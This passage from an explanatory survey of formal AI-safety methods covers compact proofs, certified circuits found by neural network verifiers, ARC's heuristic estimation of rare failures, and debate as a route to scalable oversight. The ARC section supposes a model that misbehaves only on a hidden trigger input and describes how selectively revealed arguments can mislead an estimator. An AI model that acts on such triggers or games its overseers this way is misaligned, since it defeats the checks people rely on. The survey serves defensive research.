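Each of these proofs took a lot of manual work and covered one type of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this work. A crosscoder is a variant of an SAE that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single sparse code. The paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on, and applies the ideas to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which writes simple children's stories. This model has 33 million weights, about 4,000 times as many as the Max-of-K networks.

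The method bounds the error layer by layer. The error after a layer is at most the error before it, multiplied by the most that the layer can enlarge an error, plus any new error the layer introduces. The bound compounds across layers, as structureless noise does, and becomes vacuous for the full model. The researchers describe the bounds for a single MLP layer as non-vacuous, but their evidence concerns how strongly single features dominate each neuron and doesn't include a proved level of performance.

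Some of the new error comes from interactions between features. A ReLU neuron's response to two features together generally differs from the sum of its responses to each, so the proof keeps only the feature with the largest effect on a neuron and treats the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on average. Adding a penalty during training raised its share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. This should make proofs easier, though it hasn't yet produced a useful bound for the whole model.

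Proofs for language models would also have a different goal. There is no exact specification of a good story, so the proof would bound the model's prediction loss on a fixed dataset. Running the model on the dataset already gives that loss exactly, so the compact proof would mainly test how well researchers understand the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied automated verification tools to single layers of GPT-2 and other open models, but report that the tools do not yet scale to a full model.

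### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues hope to use compact proofs to grade explanations. To test this, they count a proof's "unexplained dimensions", the numbers it has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them. Brute force has about 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions, because it looks up 64 answer scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof has about 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic proofs have 2¹² to 2¹³. Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. Part of this correlation is built in, since looking up more numbers takes more computation.

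A proof's length alone is not enough to judge the explanation behind it, because a short proof can prove almost nothing. Across all 102 proof strategies, the proofs that used more understanding gave worse bounds, since they simplified the network more. Among proofs of the same kind, the relationship reversed, and the bound was usually tighter when the network's attention scores were closer to the single pattern that the proof assumed. A fair comparison therefore has to hold either the length or the bound fixed. If one explanation gives a shorter proof and another gives a tighter bound, the method can't rank them.

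The group networks offer the best evidence that the measure is useful. Stander and colleagues had tested their coset explanation by changing parts of the network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still supported it. A high proved bound is much harder to obtain from a wrong explanation.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares several interpretability methods against standards from the philosophy of science and considers compact proofs promising. This assessment isn't fully independent, because Jaburi also worked on the group-network proofs. The paper also points out that simplicity can be measured in several ways, such as by the number of things an explanation refers to or the length of its description, and that these measures can rank explanations differently. The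 compute needed to run a proof is another measure, and a calculation that takes little compute isn't necessarily easy for a person to understand.

A poor result is harder to interpret than a good one because the explanation may be wrong, the proof may be clumsy, or the explanation may be right about everything except harmless noise. Researchers also know only the shortest proof they have found, which may be much longer than the shortest possible one. The measure can't yet separate good explanations from bad ones for language models, because the bounds for whole models are still vacuous.

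## Circuits certified by neural network verification

Compact proofs require people to work out a separate argument for each kind of network. A neural network verifier is a general-purpose program that searches for proofs automatically. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits that provably match the full network on every input in a continuous region, not only on tested inputs.

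### Bounding and branching

A user gives the verifier a network, a region of inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. The verifier tries to prove that no input in the region leads to an unsafe output, or to find one that does, called a counterexample. A typical question is whether an image classifier still gives the same label when every pixel changes by up to a small amount ε.

A small network shows how the proof works. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and an output y:

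h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1),  y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, but the verifier doesn't have this information.

1. **Intervals.** Since x is at most 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The value 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so h₂ also lies between 0 and 1. This gives y ≤ 1 − 0 = 1, which is too loose. It pairs h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, and no single input produces both.
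2. **Linear bounds.** The verifier can keep track of x by bounding each neuron with a straight line. Over this region, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For any slope α between 0 and 1, h₂ ≥ α(2x − 1). With α = 1/4, the terms in x cancel and y ≤ 0.75. No other slope gives a better bound.
3. **Branching.** The verifier splits the region at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on. For x ≤ 0, h₁ is 0, so y ≤ 0. For x ≥ 0, h₁ is exactly x, and α = 1/2 gives y ≤ x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

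In a deeper network, the verifier passes the linear bounds from layer to layer and keeps splitting wherever they are too loose. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this, tuning the slopes by gradient ascent and adding the condition from each split, such as x ≥ 0, to the bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won both tracks of the contest.

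Each undecided neuron can be on or off, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Good bounds eliminate most of these in practice, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard.

One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates why by converting 3-SAT logic puzzles into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do this.

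### The size of network that verifiers handle

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams for the previous year. In the 2026 main track, the tool α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

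The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million for the image classifier VGGNet-16. The difficulty of verification depends on the input region as well as the network's size. One network with 67 million parameters has only two inputs, and some of the VGGNet-16 problems change a single pixel. The overall count of solved problems combines large and small networks.

The dedicated transformer benchmark is much smaller. Its two image classifiers have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and the α,β-CROWN team replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. In the language benchmark, the verifier checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

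Verification can be difficult even for networks trained to make it easy. Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It ran out of time on about 5% of the problems, and the share reached 14% for one network.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN did so only once. The runner-up, vibecheck, had no recorded errors, even though its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

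### Why a circuit can fail between samples

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by patching, which replaces the activations outside the circuit with fixed values, such as zero or an average. If the output barely changes on a sample of inputs, they consider the circuit faithful.

In the two-neuron network, suppose the proposed circuit contains only h₁, and we set h₂ to zero. The circuit then outputs ReLU(x). At the sampled inputs x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, it matches the full network exactly. But at x = 1, the network outputs 0 and the circuit outputs 1. None of the sampled inputs activates h₂, so testing on them can't reveal that h₂ matters.

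Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees that rule out such failures within a stated region:

- **Input robustness.** The circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output for every input in the region, with the removed components fixed at chosen values. In the example, the two outputs differ by ReLU(2x − 1). With δ = 0.2, the circuit is therefore robust for x between −1 and 0.6, but not beyond.
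- **Patching robustness.** The circuit runs on a fixed input, while the removed components take every combination of values that the full network gives them somewhere in a region. Take the fixed input x = 0.5, where the network outputs 0.5. As another input z moves from 0.4 to 0.6, h₂ moves from 0 to 0.2. The patched circuit's output then stays between 0.3 and 0.5, which is also within 0.2 of the network's.

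Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so to certify input robustness, Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the outputs of the two parts. To certify patching robustness, they give the two parts separate inputs and copy the full network's activations for the removed components into the circuit.

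### Four meanings of "minimal"

The full network always matches itself, so a faithful circuit is informative only if it leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality. They illustrate them with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕. Equal values cancel, so the output is x₂.

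| Type | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit is still larger than necessary, because v₂ and v₃ cancel and we can remove them together. The first example in the table differs from the paper's. Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ to illustrate quasi-minimality, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five breaks it.

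### The search algorithms

The basic algorithm starts with the whole network and considers each component once, removing it if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit is still faithful. For n components, this takes n checks. A longer version repeats the process until no single removal succeeds, which makes the circuit locally minimal but can take on the order of n² checks.

A binary search needs only about log₂ n checks for n components. It puts the components in a list and tests removing different numbers of them from the start. Removing none leaves a faithful circuit and removing all of them doesn't, so at some point in the list, removing one more component must make the circuit unfaithful. The search finds such a point by repeated halving. For 72 components, this takes seven checks, but the resulting circuit is only quasi-minimal.

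The basic algorithm produces a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added. Suppose the final circuit included a component c but contained a smaller faithful circuit without c. When the algorithm tested removing c, every component of the smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the test would have succeeded and the algorithm would have removed c.

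Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if the circuit has to satisfy both kinds of robustness at once, the patching region contains the input region, and the network's activations are "closed under concatenation". This last condition means that if one input gives some components certain values and another input gives other components certain values, a single input in the patching region produces both sets of values.

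This last condition is very restrictive. It fails in the two-neuron network, where x = 1 gives h₁ = 1 and x = 0 gives h₂ = 0, but no input gives both. In a multilayer network, the first layer's activations determine the second layer's. If every first-layer pattern had to be compatible with every second-layer pattern, the second layer couldn't vary within the region. The theorem therefore doesn't establish subset-minimality for ordinary multilayer networks, including those in the paper's experiments. Their circuits might still be subset-minimal, and the robustness certificates don't depend on this condition.

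A third method looks for the smallest circuit. It uses blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit, so each faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and {c, d}, the smallest set with a member from each is {a, c}. The algorithm tests groups of one component, then two, then three, and computes the smallest such set after each round. If the verifier certifies that set as a circuit, no smaller circuit exists. Otherwise, its size is a lower limit on circuit size. Both conclusions also require monotonicity.

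### Certified circuits compared with sampled ones

Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on four small vision networks. One classifies digits (MNIST), one everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and one traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Judging by the layer sizes, the largest has about 270,000 parameters. The components are single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others.

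The researchers built each circuit from three images. The sampling method checked the circuit's output only on those images, while the certified method checked it over small regions around them. This table gives average results for input robustness. A sampled circuit "holds" if the verifier can later certify it over the same regions.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuit size | Sampled circuits that hold | Certified circuit size | Time to certify |
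|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits satisfy the guarantee by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but sampling takes less than a second. Sampling is also a weak baseline here because it uses no altered images. Testing hundreds of altered images, or searching for ones that break the circuit, would probably have narrowed the gap with much less computation than verification.

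The gap also depends on how faithfulness is measured. The main MNIST test allowed the score for the correct digit to change by up to 2. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits met the requirement. The certified circuits for this test averaged 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones.

Neural networks of this kind are continuous, so a circuit that is strictly within the tolerance at one point is also within it nearby. The paper's claim that even infinitesimal changes break sampled circuits therefore can't be true in general. In the TaxiNet experiments, 62% of the sampled circuits held for changes of up to 0.001, compared with 9.5% for changes of up to 0.005.

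Certifying larger input regions requires larger circuits. For MNIST, raising the limit on pixel changes from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average certified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. No sampled circuit held at 0.05. Each certificate covers only inputs close to three images, so it doesn't establish how the network recognises a digit in general.

Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by zero or average patching were robust to patching, depending on the network. The certified circuits were about the same size or slightly smaller. On CIFAR-10, however, they kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they simplified the network very little. Finding them took an average of 90 minutes. The verifier also ran out of time on 31% of the CIFAR-10 circuits from the simpler methods, and the reported percentages exclude these cases.

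Hadad and colleagues tested the search for the smallest circuit only on MNIST, one image at a time, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. Each image required thousands of checks. The basic algorithm sometimes found a circuit as small as the lower limit, which suggests that it can find the smallest circuit even though it checks each neuron only once.

### The cost of finding a circuit

A network with 34 components has about 17 billion possible circuits, and one with 72 has nearly 5 × 10²¹. The basic algorithm avoids trying them all, but each of its checks is an NP-hard verification problem. Finding the smallest set of components that includes at least one from every blocking set is also NP-hard, although modern solvers can often do this in practice.

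Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how much computation this takes in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Hadad and colleagues cite it among several papers showing that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute. Adolfi and colleagues also introduced the quasi-minimal circuit and the binary search that finds one. The search needs few checks, but its guarantee is so weak that the entire six-component network above counts as quasi-minimal.

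### Several circuits for one behaviour

A certified circuit need not be the only one. In the six-component network, v₁ alone computes the right output by copying x₂. The pair v₂ and v₄ also computes it, by combining x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂. These two circuits share no components and compute the output differently, but both are correct on every input and subset-minimal. Replacing v₂ with v₃, v₄ with v₅, or both gives three more.

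The full network contains all of these routes, and no test that only compares outputs can show which one is the correct explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit would favour v₁, but the smallest circuit isn't necessarily the correct one.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that this problem extends to the explanations people give for circuits. They found that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits, which Sun and Toneva (2026) describe as a many-to-many relationship in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. The problem remains whether researchers start with a proposed algorithm and look for it in the network or start with a circuit and try to interpret it. Stronger certificates wouldn't solve it either, since each of the competing circuits may qualify for one.

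### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva respond by asking an easier question: do two models work the same way, whatever that way is? They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such models, so their method, called Congruity, samples some of them:

1. Take two models, A and B. Create a variant of A by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave A's interpretation intact.
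2. Compare the models' internal activations by measuring how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other. Record whether A is closer to its own variant than to B.
3. Do the same for B, and repeat both comparisons with many variants.

If A and B share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

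The first test of the method used small transformers that detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. It covered six handwritten solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Models with the same solution scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method also detected a broader similarity between related solutions.

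Sun and Toneva then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the task of working out which of two people receives something. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Pairs of models scored an average of 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 across families. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the reason is unclear.

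Sun and Toneva also prove necessary and sufficient conditions for equivalence, based on how similar the models' activations are. But their experiments estimate the scores from samples, and the method only partly avoids the choice between rival circuits, because creating variants requires already knowing which components lie outside the circuit. Two researchers who started with different circuits for the same model would change different components and might get different scores. For the language models, Sun and Toneva used uncertified circuits from earlier studies.

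## Estimating a network's behaviour without proof or sampling

The proofs and certificates described so far cover small networks, single layers or narrow regions of inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on a substitute for proof: a program that deduces an estimate of a network's behaviour from its weights, without running the network on samples. The estimate may be wrong, and researchers can revise it when someone points out structure it left out.

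Christiano and colleagues present this kind of estimation as a third option alongside interpretability and formal verification. A program handles the argument, as with a formal proof, so no person has to understand it, but the conclusion is uncertain, as in most interpretability research.

### The presumption of independence

ARC calls the rule behind the twin-prime estimate the presumption of independence. Without information about how X and Y are related, the best guess for the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y.

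A small logic circuit shows how such an estimate works and how to revise it. Its three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true.

1. Each of the two conditions is true with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
2. Presuming that the conditions are independent, the output is 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
3. Someone then points out that both conditions contain x₂. Once x₂ is 1, they depend only on x₁ and x₃, so the revised estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is exactly right.

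Estimates for harder problems can need many revisions. Christiano and colleagues estimate the probability that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers, though by Fermat's last theorem it has none. They treat fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers as if they fell independently along the number line, which gives 2.8%. Checking the smallest relevant case lowers the estimate to 2.3%, and three further corrections move it to 1.4%, then 1.7%, then 2.2%.

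ARC wants a general program for such reasoning, called a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and output a best guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and it should be consistent with any proof among the arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

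### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's main practical motive is to estimate the probability of rare failures, which random tests usually miss. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) imagine a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

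The saving depends on the analysis being right. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

Neyman and colleagues want to use such estimates in training. One process would search for kinds of input that make a catastrophe likely, and another would adjust the model to lower the estimated probability. Ideally this would also cover inputs that nobody can produce. For instance, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular huge number, and developers couldn't test for this without factoring the number.

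### Passing cumulants from layer to layer

ARC's most detailed test case so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, from May 2026. It studies standalone multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, whose inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one such network over this input distribution, given its weights.

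The researchers use cumulant propagation, a method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The formula

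E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

where E means the average, shows the link to the presumption of independence. Presuming that X and Y are independent sets κ(X, Y) to zero. Cumulant propagation keeps track of cumulants up to a chosen order K and, with some exceptions, sets the rest to zero.

We can follow the procedure for K = 2 in a network with two inputs. The first hidden layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the output is y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

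1. The inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.
2. ReLU replaces the negative half of each input's distribution with zero. An exact integral gives h₁ and h₂ a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 each, and their covariance is still 0.
3. The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.682.
4. To get through the second ReLU, the algorithm treats h₁ − h₂ as normally distributed with this mean and variance. The estimated average of y is then 0.329.

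The true average is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The error comes from step 4, because h₁ − h₂ is zero a quarter of the time and so isn't normally distributed. A sum of many independent terms is much closer to normal, so if the second layer combined 50 neurons of each sign instead of one, the error would be about 0.1%. This is why the method works best on wide networks. Tracking higher-order cumulants also helps, since they describe how a distribution differs from a normal one.

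In a larger network, matrix multiplication still transforms the cumulants exactly. The errors come from the nonlinear functions, because the algorithm approximates each one with a series and drops the later terms. In a layer of n neurons, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so the dropped terms shrink quickly as the network gets wider. A neuron's variance (its covariance with itself) doesn't shrink. The algorithm therefore separately handles cumulants that include the same neuron more than once, and for odd K it also tracks one summary number of the next order. In tests without these two adjustments, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

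Setting unknown cumulants to zero can also produce impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and we haven't computed the covariance of X with Z. If we set that covariance to zero, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Christiano and colleagues report that cumulant propagation has all their desired properties except respect for proofs, which it lacks in cases like this one.

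### Accuracy and cost compared with sampling

A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order and 4.3 billion fourth-order, so the amount of computation rises steeply with K. A "factorised" version of the algorithm stores the highest-order cumulants in compressed form. When K is 3 or more, this cuts the running time by a factor of about n without changing the estimate.

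The main theorem concerns networks with a fixed number of layers, random normal weights and polynomial activation functions. For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of ε². The factorised algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε² is at most about 1/n², so its speed advantage grows in proportion to the width.

This is an asymptotic guarantee about the average over random networks. It doesn't bound the error for any particular network or establish how wide a network must be before the advantage appears. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the paper's results for ReLU networks are measurements, although the researchers believe the proofs can be extended to ReLU.

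The tests covered ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. At width 256, with the same amount of computation, the factorised algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow, deep networks, raising K could increase the error.

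The method's squared error grew roughly as the number of layers to the power K, so for K = 3, doubling the depth makes it about eight times larger. Sampling error, by contrast, doesn't grow with depth. The comparison counts arithmetic operations but leaves out redundant ones that a better implementation would avoid. In the current code, minor operations that hardly affect this count take up most of the running time.

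The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. With K = 3, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities around two in a million, its typical error was under 30%, while a sample of that size would contain such an event about 1% of the time. The algorithm remained better than sampling and three other methods down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million.

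### The conjecture that estimation can match sampling

ARC conjectures that this success isn't special to random networks. In the version that Neyman and colleagues call the matching sampling principle, every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network. Given the explanation, the estimator should be at least as accurate as random sampling in about the same running time.

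As stated, this is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the answer. Neyman and colleagues therefore give the network a second input, the context, and require accurate estimates on average over randomly chosen contexts. The explanation is too short to list an answer for every context, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

Neyman and colleagues also require the estimator to be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average as about 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural evidence that the other inputs behave the same way. They have no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture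 isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. In the "train and explain" version of the conjecture, a second algorithm has access to the whole training history and builds the explanation as the network learns, in about the same time as training. If it took exactly as long as training, it would double the total computing time, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

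The 2026 paper repeats the conjecture and gives an example of how bold it is. If it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. They would instead reason about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the two networks' strategies.

Matching the accuracy of sampling wouldn't be enough to deal with rare failures. If an event has probability p, the expected squared error from N samples is about p/N, while always answering "zero" gives a squared error of p². When p is below 1/N, answering "zero" is more accurate than sampling. An estimator could therefore satisfy the conjecture's accuracy requirement and still output zero for every failure too rare to sample. Neyman and colleagues expect that a method which matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained networks, because these have more structure to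 exploit, but the conjecture doesn't imply this.

### Evidence on trained networks

Most of the evidence comes from random problems, which contain no learned structure. Besides random MLPs, Neyman and colleagues report mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on random logic formulas and on the permanent of random matrices.

The researchers began their work on trained networks with a very wide hidden layer whose incoming weights are random, followed by a trained output layer. Ordinary cumulant propagation drops high-order cumulants, which can fail here because training may make some of them large. Their plan is to record the important quantities during training and pass them to the estimator as the explanation. In 2025 they could finish the calculation only when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input.

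The 2026 paper also used its estimates to train an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random MLP of width 16, lowering the estimated difference between them instead of a difference measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the estimates may become less accurate as the weights stop being random. Separating the weights into a learned part and a random part might fix this, but they leave that to future work.

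Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he proposes finding mechanistic explanations of how powerful networks behave in training, using them to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and then training models against those predictions. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

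The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, for example by training a network. He thinks this is less likely than not. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

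In the comments, Christiano acknowledges that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He says explaining AlgZoo, a set of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. One commenter claimed to have computed the accuracy of several AlgZoo networks directly from their weights, including one with 432 parameters, but had not published the code.

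### Whether an unproved estimate gives any assurance

One objection is that an estimate offers no assurance if overlooked structure can overturn it. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the reasoning that gave 2.8% for fourth powers gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution, but there is none. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through a particular algebraic formula, and taking this into account lowers the estimate to 0. The original probability didn't include the risk of having overlooked such structure.

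True arguments can also mislead an estimator. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimator starts with a guess of 0 for their sum. If A is 1 and the other two are −1, the sum is −1, but a proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. Someone who chooses which facts to reveal can exploit this, whereas a valid proof establishes its conclusion whoever supplies it. Christiano and colleagues show that letting two opponents choose the arguments doesn't always solve the problem.

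They reply that proofs of this kind are probably out of reach for large systems. A proof that simulated billiard balls on a huge table will spread out as expected would have to rule out every arrangement that behaves differently, possibly including patterns that copy themselves. An estimate only has to account for the structure found so far. It can also rely on the assumption that structureless noise mostly cancels out, which a worst-case proof can't.

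Neyman and colleagues add that the estimator doesn't need to verify an explanation produced by a trusted algorithm that follows training. A solution to the "train and explain" version would guarantee that the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. This guarantee would be a theorem about the estimator, so each network wouldn't need a separate proof.

This is a good reply to developers who would otherwise rely on sampling, because sampling also gives little assurance about rare failures. But ARC has proved such a guarantee only for random networks, and a small average error doesn't rule out a large error on one network. Developers can check estimates against samples when failures are fairly common, but not when the estimated probability is 10⁻¹⁸. They would then have to trust that the explanation hadn't missed a common cause of the three conditions.

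## Debate protocols and what they prove

A theorem about debate models two AI systems as players in a game, so it doesn't require an explanation of how their networks work. It establishes which questions a limited judge can settle correctly by watching the two systems argue. The set of questions depends on how much computing power the players have and what kinds of argument the rules allow.

### The original model

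Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and used computational complexity theory to describe its power. In their model, a prover defends an answer and a critic attacks it. The judge works in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. As Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, the 2018 paper proved that such a judge can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using polynomial memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially many steps.

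A halving search lets a judge check a calculation that is too long to read. Suppose the prover claims that a calculation of 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, ends in "yes".

1. The prover states what the computer's memory contains halfway through.
2. The critic picks the half that it considers wrong.
3. They repeat this on the chosen half, then on half of that, and so on.
4. After 40 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

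If the final answer is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, so an honest critic can lead the judge to it. If the answer is right and the prover is honest, every path ends at a correct step. But honest players must know the memory's contents at each halfway point, and the 2018 theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power to work this out.

These theorems model human judgement as an oracle, a function that the players and the judge can query without seeing how it works. One query might be "is this clause fair to the tenant?" The oracle is the main reason for having two players. Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE, but his theorem requires a mathematically precise description of the whole calculation. It can fail when the calculation includes a black-box oracle, while the debate theorem holds for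 every oracle.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the assumption of unlimited computing power for honest players. Their definition has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, the honest prover persuades the judge with probability at least c, whatever the critic does.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, the honest critic keeps the chance that the judge accepts it to at most s, whatever the prover does.

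Here c is above one half and s is below it. The honest player must win with limited computing time, even against an opponent with no limit.

Suppose a calculation takes T steps and uses an amount S of memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honest players need time proportional to T log T and the judge needs time proportional to S log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. These bounds follow from the halving search, which takes log₂ T rounds (20 for a million steps). In each round, an honest player can rerun the calculation while the judge reads one memory state. Only the last step needs a human judgement.

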